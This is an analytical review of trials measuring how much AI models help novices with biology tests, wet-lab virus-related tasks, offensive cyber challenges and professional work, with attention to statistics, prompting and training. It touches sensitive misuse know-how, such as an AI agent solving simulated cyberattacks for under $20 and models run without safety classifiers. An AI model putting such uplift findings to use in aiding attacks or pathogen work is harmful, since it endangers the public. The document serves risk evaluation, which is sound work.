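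On the MBCT, the models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices using them scored 25.3, an elicitation gap of 24 points. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5 percent and the novices 42.2, a gap of 18 points. Chance probably doesn't explain all of either gap. If the treatment arm gave at most 80 answers on the MBCT and 56 on LAB-Bench, as the study's design suggests, the margins of error on its scores are at least 10 and 13 points. The same ten people gave all the answers, which makes the margins somewhat wider. The LAB-Bench gap is less certain because it is smaller and its margin of error is wider.

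Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, with novices using models scoring 27.8 percent and the best model alone scoring 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the novices' score corresponds to only five right answers out of 18, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 51 percent, which includes the best model's score. Some participants also found questions from this benchmark posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data for it early, but web access may still have given participants help that a model answering from memory did not have.

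### Is the comparison fair?

Several choices lowered the models' scores. On the written benchmarks, the researchers gave each model a fixed prompt with no examples, while participants could ask follow-up questions, consult several models and spend an hour and a half. Better prompts or several attempts per question would probably have raised the model-alone scores and widened the gap. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero.

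Zhang and colleagues present the MBCT and LAB-Bench as examples of the best single model outscoring novices with models, but participants could not know in advance which model was best. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 21.1 percent and the average was 10.7, so someone who picked a model at random could expect about half the best model's score. Comparing novices with the best model therefore counts the difficulty of choosing a model as part of the elicitation gap. This is reasonable for measuring what a well-informed user could achieve, but it is less informative about how people handle the answers they receive.

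The gap can disappear when novices are compared with the average score of the models. On the HPCT, novices scored 41.3 percent and the models averaged 41.1 percent. The best model presumably scored higher than that average, so the gap could be substantial if novices were compared with it instead.

The researchers also added Claude Opus 4 to the tool after Anthropic released it about halfway through the study. Only 11 percent of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the most messages, 33.5 percent. A fairer comparison would weight each model's score by how often participants used it, because the weighted average is what they would have scored by copying their chosen models' answers.

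The Long-Form Virology scores for people and models are not strictly comparable, because the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions. That part accounted for 3 of the 10 criteria used to grade the models, so the researchers graded people on the other seven.

These problems make the exact size of each gap unreliable, but the 24-point gap on the MBCT is large enough that it probably reflects, at least partly, how novices used the models.

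### Under-reliance

Zhang and colleagues suggest that under-reliance is part of the explanation. Researchers usually measure it by recording a person's first answer, showing them the model's, and then recording whether they change their answer. Two common measures, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), are how often people switch to the model's answer and, for numerical answers, how far they move towards it. Neither measure shows whether the change improved the answer, so researchers also need to know which answer was right.

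People can accept the AI's answer when it is right or reject it when it is wrong, both of which help. They can also accept a wrong answer, which is over-reliance, or reject a right one, which is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that sorted decisions into these four outcomes. People who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

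Zhang and colleagues did not collect answers from before participants first consulted a model, so they could not count these outcomes directly. A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Suppose participants follow the model on a share f of questions and otherwise do as well as the control arm, and suppose they can't tell when the model is right. Their score is then:

score = f × (model alone) + (1 − f) × (control arm)

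On the HPCT, the scores of 41.3, 41.1 and 10.4 percent give an f of about 1, so novices did as well as if they had copied an average model every time. The table does not include the control arm's score on the MBCT, but it was probably similar to the 5 to 10 percent on the other two tests with the same format. That would give an f between 0.38 and 0.46, meaning novices scored as if they had followed the best model on fewer than half of the questions.

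Novices who scored below the model may have followed a weaker one, or asked about something slightly different from the question on the page. One participant's notes on an MBCT question describe asking a model to write out a procedure, comparing it with the answer choices, and using individual facts to eliminate options. This seems sensible, but it replaces one question the model might have got right with several smaller ones whose answers the participant had to combine. Another participant wrote that they got past difficult moments on an HPCT question by relying on the model or moving on.

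The question format also means that small changes to a model's answers can lower scores a lot. On the VCT, HPCT and MBCT, people had to select every correct statement from a list, and the main score gave no credit for a partly right answer. If a model judges all six statements in a question correctly, and a novice has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly changing each judgment, the full answer stays correct only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the time.

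### Checking answers and choosing between models

Most participants engaged with the models rather than ignoring them. Zhang and colleagues report that 80.5 percent asked for direct answers, 83.1 percent tried to verify what a model told them, and 51.9 percent were unsure which model to believe when they compared answers. The researchers had a language model label the behaviour described in participants' written reflections, so the figures cover only what participants chose to mention.

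The paper describes the percentages as shares of its 57 participants, but 83.1 percent is not a possible share of 57 people or any smaller group. It matches 64 out of 77, and the other two percentages match 62 and 40 out of 77. The researchers probably counted a person once for each benchmark, in which case the ten people in the written cohort could make up as many as 60 of the 77.

Checking helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A novice who looks up a virology question finds papers written for virologists, and one participant in the control arm complained that the sources were far too complex to understand. A novice who checks a correct answer may find something that merely seems to contradict it.

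People can also check one model's answer against another's, and this sometimes works. On one VCT question, Claude approved a step that Gemini warned against, which prompted the participant to do more research. But the participant still had to decide which model was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. When the systems disagreed, teams switched to an AI's answer only 45 percent of the time, even when one of the systems was right. If a team's own answer was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. People seem to treat a model's agreement with them as evidence, so a second model can make it easier to keep a wrong answer.

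Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in that study. Teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to get help, and AI advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Both rates are low, so these results don't show that people generally reject good advice. Teams that were better at answering questions were not reliably better at using the AI, and some of the strongest relied on it too little.

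### Pay without incentives

Low effort is a poor explanation of the gap, although most participants in the written cohort received $28 an hour regardless of how well they did and so may have had little reason to try hard. Zhang and colleagues mention the hourly pay only to argue that participants had no motive to cheat. The easiest approach was to paste in the question and copy the answer, which would probably have raised participants' scores on the MBCT. The participants who lost points may have been the ones who tried to improve on the model.

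Experiments on incentives support this doubt. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy did not improve raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money made people with AI advice more accurate by getting them to override the advice more often. That helps when the advice is bad, but on a test where the model is much better than the person, more overriding would probably widen the gap.

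*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared several reward schemes and found that dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved performance, while fixed ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. A bonus might still have helped the novices in the biology study if it had made them ask better questions, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Did deferring to the models help?

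Zhang and colleagues write that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. They give no figure for this, and they did not assign anyone to defer, so the association could exist even if deferring made no difference.

Question difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation for why people score higher when they defer. Suppose people answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and get 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones right whether or not they defer. The models agree and sound convincing on easy questions, so people defer on 90 percent of those but only 30 percent of the hard ones. They therefore defer on 120 questions and get 78 of them right, or 65 percent. They get 22 of the other 80 right, or 27.5 percent. Deferring appears to more than double accuracy, although in this example it has no effect.

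People who defer to the model may also differ from those who don't. Some participants had experience testing language models, and they might both trust the models more and write better prompts.

The model-alone scores are better evidence for deferring to the model than the association is. If a model scores 49.2 percent on the MBCT by itself, someone who gives it each question unchanged and submits its answer should score about the same. The participants scored 25.3 percent. This argument holds only for tests where the model is clearly stronger than the person. On Humanity's Last Exam, copying even the best model's answers would have slightly lowered the novices' score, if the measured scores are taken at face value.

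To test whether deferring to the model helps, researchers could randomly choose some people in the treatment arm and tell them to submit the model's answer unless they find a specific error in it. Random assignment would tend to balance difficulty and experience between these people and the rest of the arm, so the difference in average scores would estimate the effect of the instruction.

### Offensive cyber tasks

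*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran for the AI Security Institute. RAND recruited 157 people, ranging from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three simulated attacks of increasing difficulty, each divided into a series of questions.

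The results were much weaker than in the biology study. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI, and most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, access to the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

In terms of the earlier regression, the interaction between the model and technical skill is 5 − 18 = −13 points, which would mean that the model partly closes the gap between novices and more skilled people. The evidence for this is weak because, if the two groups were equal in size, each arm had about 39 people from each, and the margin of error on the difference between the two uplifts would be nearly 30 points.

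Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but helped less with carrying out the later steps. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who failed, so the models' effect on who finished could distort them. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those who did needed three or more follow-up messages.

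RAND sorted participants by technical skill rather than skill with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) looked at both in a live security contest. Participants who knew little about such contests but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate contest experience and little AI experience solved few challenges. The contest did not randomly assign access to AI, so participants skilled with AI may also have had other advantages.

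The RAND trial lacked a model-alone score, so its results could mean that the 2025 models were too weak for the harder attacks or that participants used them badly. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) came close to supplying that score by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had up to eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

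The follow-up used different models and a different interface from those the participants had used, so it can't show how much of the difference came from better models and how much from an agent doing the work that a person had to do in a chat window. One model also built on progress that another had left on the target system, which may have made some challenges easier. Testing the 2025 models in the same agent would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the agent.

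## Weak prompting or wrong advice: the 2025 wet-lab trial

Researchers also disagree about whether the models or the people using them fell short in the wet-lab trial mentioned earlier, in which novices did physical experiments with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found no significant benefit on their main measure in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Some readers concluded that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply, and others that the models of mid-2025 were too weak. The researchers suspected that participants had not learned to use the models well. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that many had settled on a wrong design before they began the experiment.

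### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Most of the trial's researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit that measures how much AI models help people with biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the trial's techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the treatment arm and 76 to the control arm.

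Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone had internet access, but the researchers blocked AI tools in the control arm, including AI-generated search summaries. The treatment arm could also use any model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and switch between them. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were available from the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August. The models ran without safety classifiers, which removed one obstacle that ordinary users face.

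The trial had five tasks: accurately pipetting tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers called the middle three the core tasks because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

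### Few finishers in either arm

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. Two more finishers in the group with models would have given that group the higher success rate.

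The team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

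The biggest difference was in cell culture, where a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, gave a P value of 0.059. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 versus 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the people who remained in the model group may differ from those who remained in the group without a model.

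The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 2 percent of the control arm (0.12 × 0.18) and 3 percent of the treatment arm would have completed the sequence. The actual rates were roughly two to three times as high. Some participants in both arms were evidently much better at this work than others.

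Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It accounts for differences in ability between participants, and its estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on results from the other tasks. For the core sequence it gives a risk ratio of 1.32, even though the raw ratio is 0.79, because the treatment arm did better on four of the five tasks. For a typical new task of the same kind, it predicts a ratio of 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range. The estimated probability that AI models help at all with such a task is 85.5 percent.

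When success is rare, these ratios correspond to small gains in percentage points. If 6.6 percent of people finish the core sequence unaided, a ratio of 1.32 means that 8.7 percent finish with a model, a gain of about two points. The top of that estimate's interval, 2.35, would mean about 16 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after the main results were in, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. It is still the better guide to the size of the effect, because nine finishers are too few to estimate it well from the registered comparison.

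The treatment arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, all except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and reports a lead at 16 of 17.) These leads are weaker evidence than 21 leads in 22 independent comparisons would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in one arm start a task, that arm will tend to stay ahead for most of it. In a regression on how far each person got, the probability that models helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

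More of the participants with models started tasks, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Like the novices in RAND's cyber trial, they seem to have gained most at the beginning.

### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. They asked what share of each arm would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median answers, and its last two columns are calculated from those medians.

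| Forecasters | Control arm | Treatment arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The virologists expected the novices to do far better than they did, even without a model. But the ratio of the virologists' median forecasts with and without a model was nearly the same as the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32, so they were the most accurate about relative uplift. This may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists, and the ratio of two medians is not quite the same as a forecast any of them made.

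The researchers were also too optimistic. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the treatment arm would finish. The real rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected 7 percent of people with models to finish if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a narrow range given that few forecasters could yet have seen the models.

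### Signs of weak use

Before random assignment, all participants took the same four-hour course on using language models. It covered how to write prompts, use image and document features, and catch invented answers, with general examples unrelated to the tasks. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Participants then went eight weeks without coaching.

Participants' total use of the models over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), or about 36,000 per session for the heaviest user. Some of the lightest users may have left early, since 13 people in the treatment arm missed too many sessions to count as having followed the protocol.

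Hong and colleagues report that 40 percent of the treatment arm never uploaded an image. This looks like a missed opportunity, because a photograph of a dish or an instrument often shows what a novice can't put into words. But the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's products, since the data from Claude did not record uploads. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so some of the 40 percent may have sent it images.

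Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website. Yet both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and the eighth week, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people in the control arm came to think models would have helped them more. People with models may have been learning the models' limits, or may have given up on tools they had never learned to use.

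Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for why models that beat experts on biology tests helped novices so little. The first is that the tests may overstate the models' value to a beginner, because experts write the questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up. The second is that the participants may have lacked prompting skill that four hours of training could not give them, in which case the trial understates what more proficient novices could achieve. The researchers think both could be true and don't say how much each contributed. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate of risk.

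One of the trial's senior authors works at METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, and gave a similar reading in a personal commentary on its website. The commentary suggests that the trial could understate what people will eventually do with the same models, because many participants may be slow to learn to use them well and other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. It also treats the result as a sign that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had thought. It says only more data will show whether the missing image uploads mattered.

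### Why the usage data settle little

The researchers found no clear sign that participants gained more if they used the models more or had more experience with them beforehand. One might expect such a pattern if using the models poorly had held participants back.

Within the treatment arm, people who used more tokens per session had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For image uploads, the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52). Neither prior experience with language models (P = 0.12) nor prior experience in biology (P = 0.27) significantly moderated uplift.

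People who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The association was about as strong in the treatment arm (odds ratio 1.84) as in the control arm (1.95), so nonverbal reasoning did not noticeably change the uplift from AI.

These results are much weaker evidence than they seem against the explanation that participants used the models poorly. The researchers could test the effect of skill with models only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Skill probably mattered least for cell culture, since participants easily got usable step-by-step instructions for it. It was also the task for which they needed the models least, as more than half of the control arm managed it. Participants had far more trouble getting good answers about cloning, where a model had to analyse DNA sequences.

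The trial was also too small to detect most moderators, which usually takes many more people than detecting a main effect. If half of the participants were experienced with models, each half would have about 38 people per arm. The difference in cell culture uplift between the halves would then have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, while the overall uplift on that task was 13.5 points. Even if experienced users had received all of the benefit, 27 points for them and nothing for everyone else, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference between the halves only about 40 percent of the time.

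Token counts don't measure skill. A participant who asks one precise question and gets the right answer uses few tokens, while someone who is stuck may use thousands. If struggling participants wrote more, heavy use would look useless even if it helped each of them. The same goes for images, which people may have uploaded mainly when something had already gone wrong. Hong and colleagues take the lack of a link between use and success as a hint that good results require prompting expertise. That may be right, but the data would look much the same if the models had given everyone poor advice.

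### Wrong designs behind the failed experiments

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND used the transcripts and notebooks to look for where participants failed. They focused on the part of the cloning task done entirely on a computer. Participants had the sequences of a set of DNA fragments and had to choose which to join and how. A model should be at its best here, because this part needs no manual skill and the sequences contain the information needed to choose.

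In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the treatment arm who requested any materials requested the right ones, but only 12 of them made the correct plasmids. Those figures suggested that nearly everyone had a sound plan and that most then failed in the lab.

The original count included anyone whose request contained the right fragments, even if they had also asked for several others. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination of fragments, and four more had used the right fragments but the wrong method. Only 29 had a design that could have worked.

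| Stage of the cloning task | People in the treatment arm | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Made the correct plasmids | 12 | 41% |

The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 (about two thirds) had a design that could not have worked, so better lab skills alone would not have been enough for them.

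The 41 percent is an upper limit. People who chose the right design may also have been better at lab work, so those who chose a wrong one might have failed anyway. Counting only the last attempt could also exaggerate the share of design errors. Someone who started with the right design, failed at the bench, and then switched to a wrong one would count as having failed at design.

Even so, correct advice on this one design decision could have turned a small deficit in cloning into an uplift of 6 to 14 percentage points, provided that participants followed it. If all 60 people had used a correct design and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have made the plasmids, or 32 percent of the treatment arm. If the 31 people with wrong designs were only half as likely as the others to succeed with a correct one, the figure would be 24 percent. The control arm's rate was 18 percent.

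The breakdown covers only the treatment arm, so it doesn't show that the models' advice was worse than the internet's. People in the control arm probably chose wrong designs too. Both arms requested the right materials at similar rates, although people with models made their first requests sooner. In cloning, the models apparently helped people reach a plan faster but didn't improve the plan.

The models were clearly responsible for part of this. Hong and colleagues had already noted that they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they frequently gave incorrect advice. But wrong advice and weak prompting can both be part of the explanation, because Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models' error rate depended on prompt quality. A participant who pasted in the sequences and stated a clear goal could get a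 different answer from the same model than one who asked vaguely for help with cloning.

The reanalysis also weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the barrier. In a second SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge that claim more broadly. They distinguish routine techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work, from expert judgment, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes. They estimate that a novice can learn routine techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while expert judgment takes years. The control arm's results partly support their argument. Cell culture is reputed to depend on skills passed on in person, yet 55 percent of novices managed it in eight weeks with only the internet.

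In the same trial, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plasmid design still failed, and fewer than one in five people in either arm produced the virus. Some might have succeeded with more time, but after eight weeks a lack of practical skill was still holding many people back.

### Poor prompts and newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the 2025 models with models from 2026. They found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones no longer make, and handled low-quality prompts much less well. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong fragments and method, while a 2026 model recommends the correct ones. They expect trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

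If newer models need less prompting skill, uplift should rise for everyone, and most for the least skilled. In this example, people with a correct design succeed at the bench 41 percent of the time, as in the trial. The other figures are invented, and the example assumes that people with a wrong design always fail.

| | Correct advice, good prompt | Correct advice, poor prompt | Success, good prompt | Success, poor prompt |
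|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 20% | 29% | 8% |
| Newer model | 95% | 85% | 39% | 35% |

Compared with a control arm at 18 percent, the older model raises skilled prompters' results by 11 points and lowers unskilled prompters' by 10. The newer model raises skilled prompters' results by 21 points and unskilled prompters' by 17, so the difference in uplift between the two groups shrinks from about 21 points to 4. A trial with the newer model might well find that prompting skill makes no difference, but that result would not be evidence about whether skill mattered in 2025.

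This matters for misuse because novices' difficulty in getting good answers from a model gives some protection against it. That protection is unreliable if each new generation of models removes part of it without any effort by the user. Uplift estimates for the people who know least about using a model are the most likely to be out of date.

It is less certain how far the improvement extends beyond this task. A strong model can still answer a vague prompt about DNA fragments if the sequences are in the conversation, because it can work out the rest. But better reasoning would not have supplied the symptoms that participants in the Oxford medical trial left out. Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models' advice rather than the results of people who followed it.

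Newer models still make serious errors on harder versions of the same work. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan a complete cloning experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 30.6 percent, and passed 27 percent of the tasks that required a full protocol. Lack of basic knowledge rarely caused the failures, and an experienced molecular biologist would catch many of the errors in a routine check.

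With ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks (72 percent) at least once. An expert who could recognise the correct plan among the ten would do far better than someone who accepted the first. Novices may get little from the extra attempts, because choosing between ten plausible protocols takes knowledge they lack. On this kind of task, a skilled user's advantage seems to be shifting from asking the question to checking the answer.

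Prompts still matter when the model has to decide what is important. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next step. (This test is unrelated to the LAB-Bench questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues.) The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed. A novice would not know to supply such a hint, which an expert would probably include without thinking. The scores are low partly because the researchers reworked any task that an agent passed easily.

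A repeat of the 2025 trial with current models would test this directly, and the 2025 results give a rough idea of what to expect. About 14 people in the treatment arm produced the virus, and four of them also completed the cloning. The researchers supplied the plasmids for virus production, so people who failed at cloning could still attempt that step. If better advice let everyone succeed at cloning but changed nothing else, at most those 14 people, or 18 percent of the arm, would finish the core sequence. If they succeeded at cloning 41 percent of the time, about 7 percent of the arm would finish, which happens to be the forecasters' median for 2026. A much higher figure would require the newer models to help people at the bench as well.

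## What training and practice change

Researchers often train all their participants, because giving people an unfamiliar tool without explanation would be a poor test of it. The wet-lab trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, for example, gave its participants a four-hour course. Few researchers have assigned training at random, which is the only way to estimate how much it adds to uplift.

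### Training everyone or training some

Suppose a trial has three randomly assigned groups: a control arm without the model, people with the model and no training, and people with the model who have taken a course. The effect of the course on uplift is:

(trained − control) − (untrained − control) = trained − untrained

A study can measure how much a course changes uplift by comparing trained and untrained people who both have the model, because the control group's result cancels out. This works only if the course helps people solely through the model. A course on prompting might also teach people to break a problem into parts, which would help them without a model too. Detecting that requires a fourth group that takes the course but has no model.

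In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, all 60 students had training in GPT-4 beforehand. Without an untrained group to compare, we can't tell whether untrained students would have gained less or just as much.

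Other trials give the training only to people who get the model. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) offered the control group a tutorial on the AI assistant only after the task, and 62 percent wanted to see it. Wiles and colleagues also gave their consultants ChatGPT and training together. Such trials can show that the combination works, but not how much of the effect comes from the training and how much from the model.

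Comparing the same people before and after training doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of practice. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), people wrote better prompts and had better conversations with a chatbot after training, with no detectable difference between the three sets of guidelines they followed. By then they had also completed three practice sessions, which could account for some or all of the improvement.

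### Ten minutes of training for law students

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomised training among 164 law students who took an exam in spotting legal issues. Some students worked without AI, some could use a language model if they wished, and some had the same option after about ten minutes of training.

Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with the same AI access, or about a third of a letter grade (P = 0.027). That P value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.51, so the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to half a letter grade. Access without training did not improve grades, and untrained students with access wrote shorter answers than students without AI.

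Only 26 percent of the untrained students used the model, compared with 41 percent of the trained students. Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the benefit of training came mainly from more students using the model, rather than from students using it better, though the confidence intervals are wide.

Wider use probably can't explain the whole gain. If the three groups were about the same size, training persuaded only about eight more students to use the model. For those eight to produce the entire gain, each would have had to score 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points higher, nearly the difference between a C and an A. If training helped everyone who used the model equally, the gain would be a more believable 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66 points each. Chance may also have inflated the estimate.

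### When training makes people follow bad advice

Getting people to use a model more helps only if the model is good at the task. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment in which 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting techniques.

On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it finished about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster, and produced work that graders rated over 40 percent higher. Other consultants received a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Of those working without AI, 84.5 percent solved it, compared with about 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and only about 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and a prompting overview.

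Each group had roughly 125 people for this case, so the 10-point difference between the two groups with GPT-4 has a margin of error of about 12 points and may be chance. It is still a reason for caution, because a prompting overview that teaches people how to get more out of a model, but not where the model fails, may simply make them trust it more.

### Two kinds of training at Gap Inc.

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One group learned Copilot's features and basic prompt syntax. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised refining prompts over several turns. Each person then wrote a response to three common concerns about AI at the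 company.

The "thought partner" group scored 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.22). The test had little chance of detecting a difference because the language model that graded the documents gave 68 percent of them full marks. Human graders were much stricter, giving a sample of the documents an average of 11.8. In a later analysis of full marks alone, 77.0 percent of the "thought partner" group received them, compared with 61.8 percent of the other group, an odds ratio of 2.07 (interval 1.12 to 3.83).

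The researchers chose to compare the share of people with full marks after seeing how many scores were at the maximum, and the comparison has other problems. In the "thought partner" group, 55 percent handed in no document, compared with 37 percent of the other group. Depending on how the missing people would have done, the true effect on that share could be anywhere from −10 to +31 percentage points. Also, one group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

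The afternoon group had also just finished a frustrating exercise in pairs. Each pair had to meet by video call, talk through a plan, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript, while the morning pairs could use Copilot however they liked. Many afternoon pairs never connected. Overall, the afternoon pairs scored 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the morning pairs, and 27 percent of them produced nothing, compared with 4 percent. About a third of the score gap disappears after adjusting for length, which the grader tended to reward. Even so, requiring pairs to use AI in a set way seems to have done more harm than good here.

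### Doctors with and without a course

Two trials of doctors using a model for diagnosis had very different results, though training may not explain the difference. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, but had no training in prompting. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

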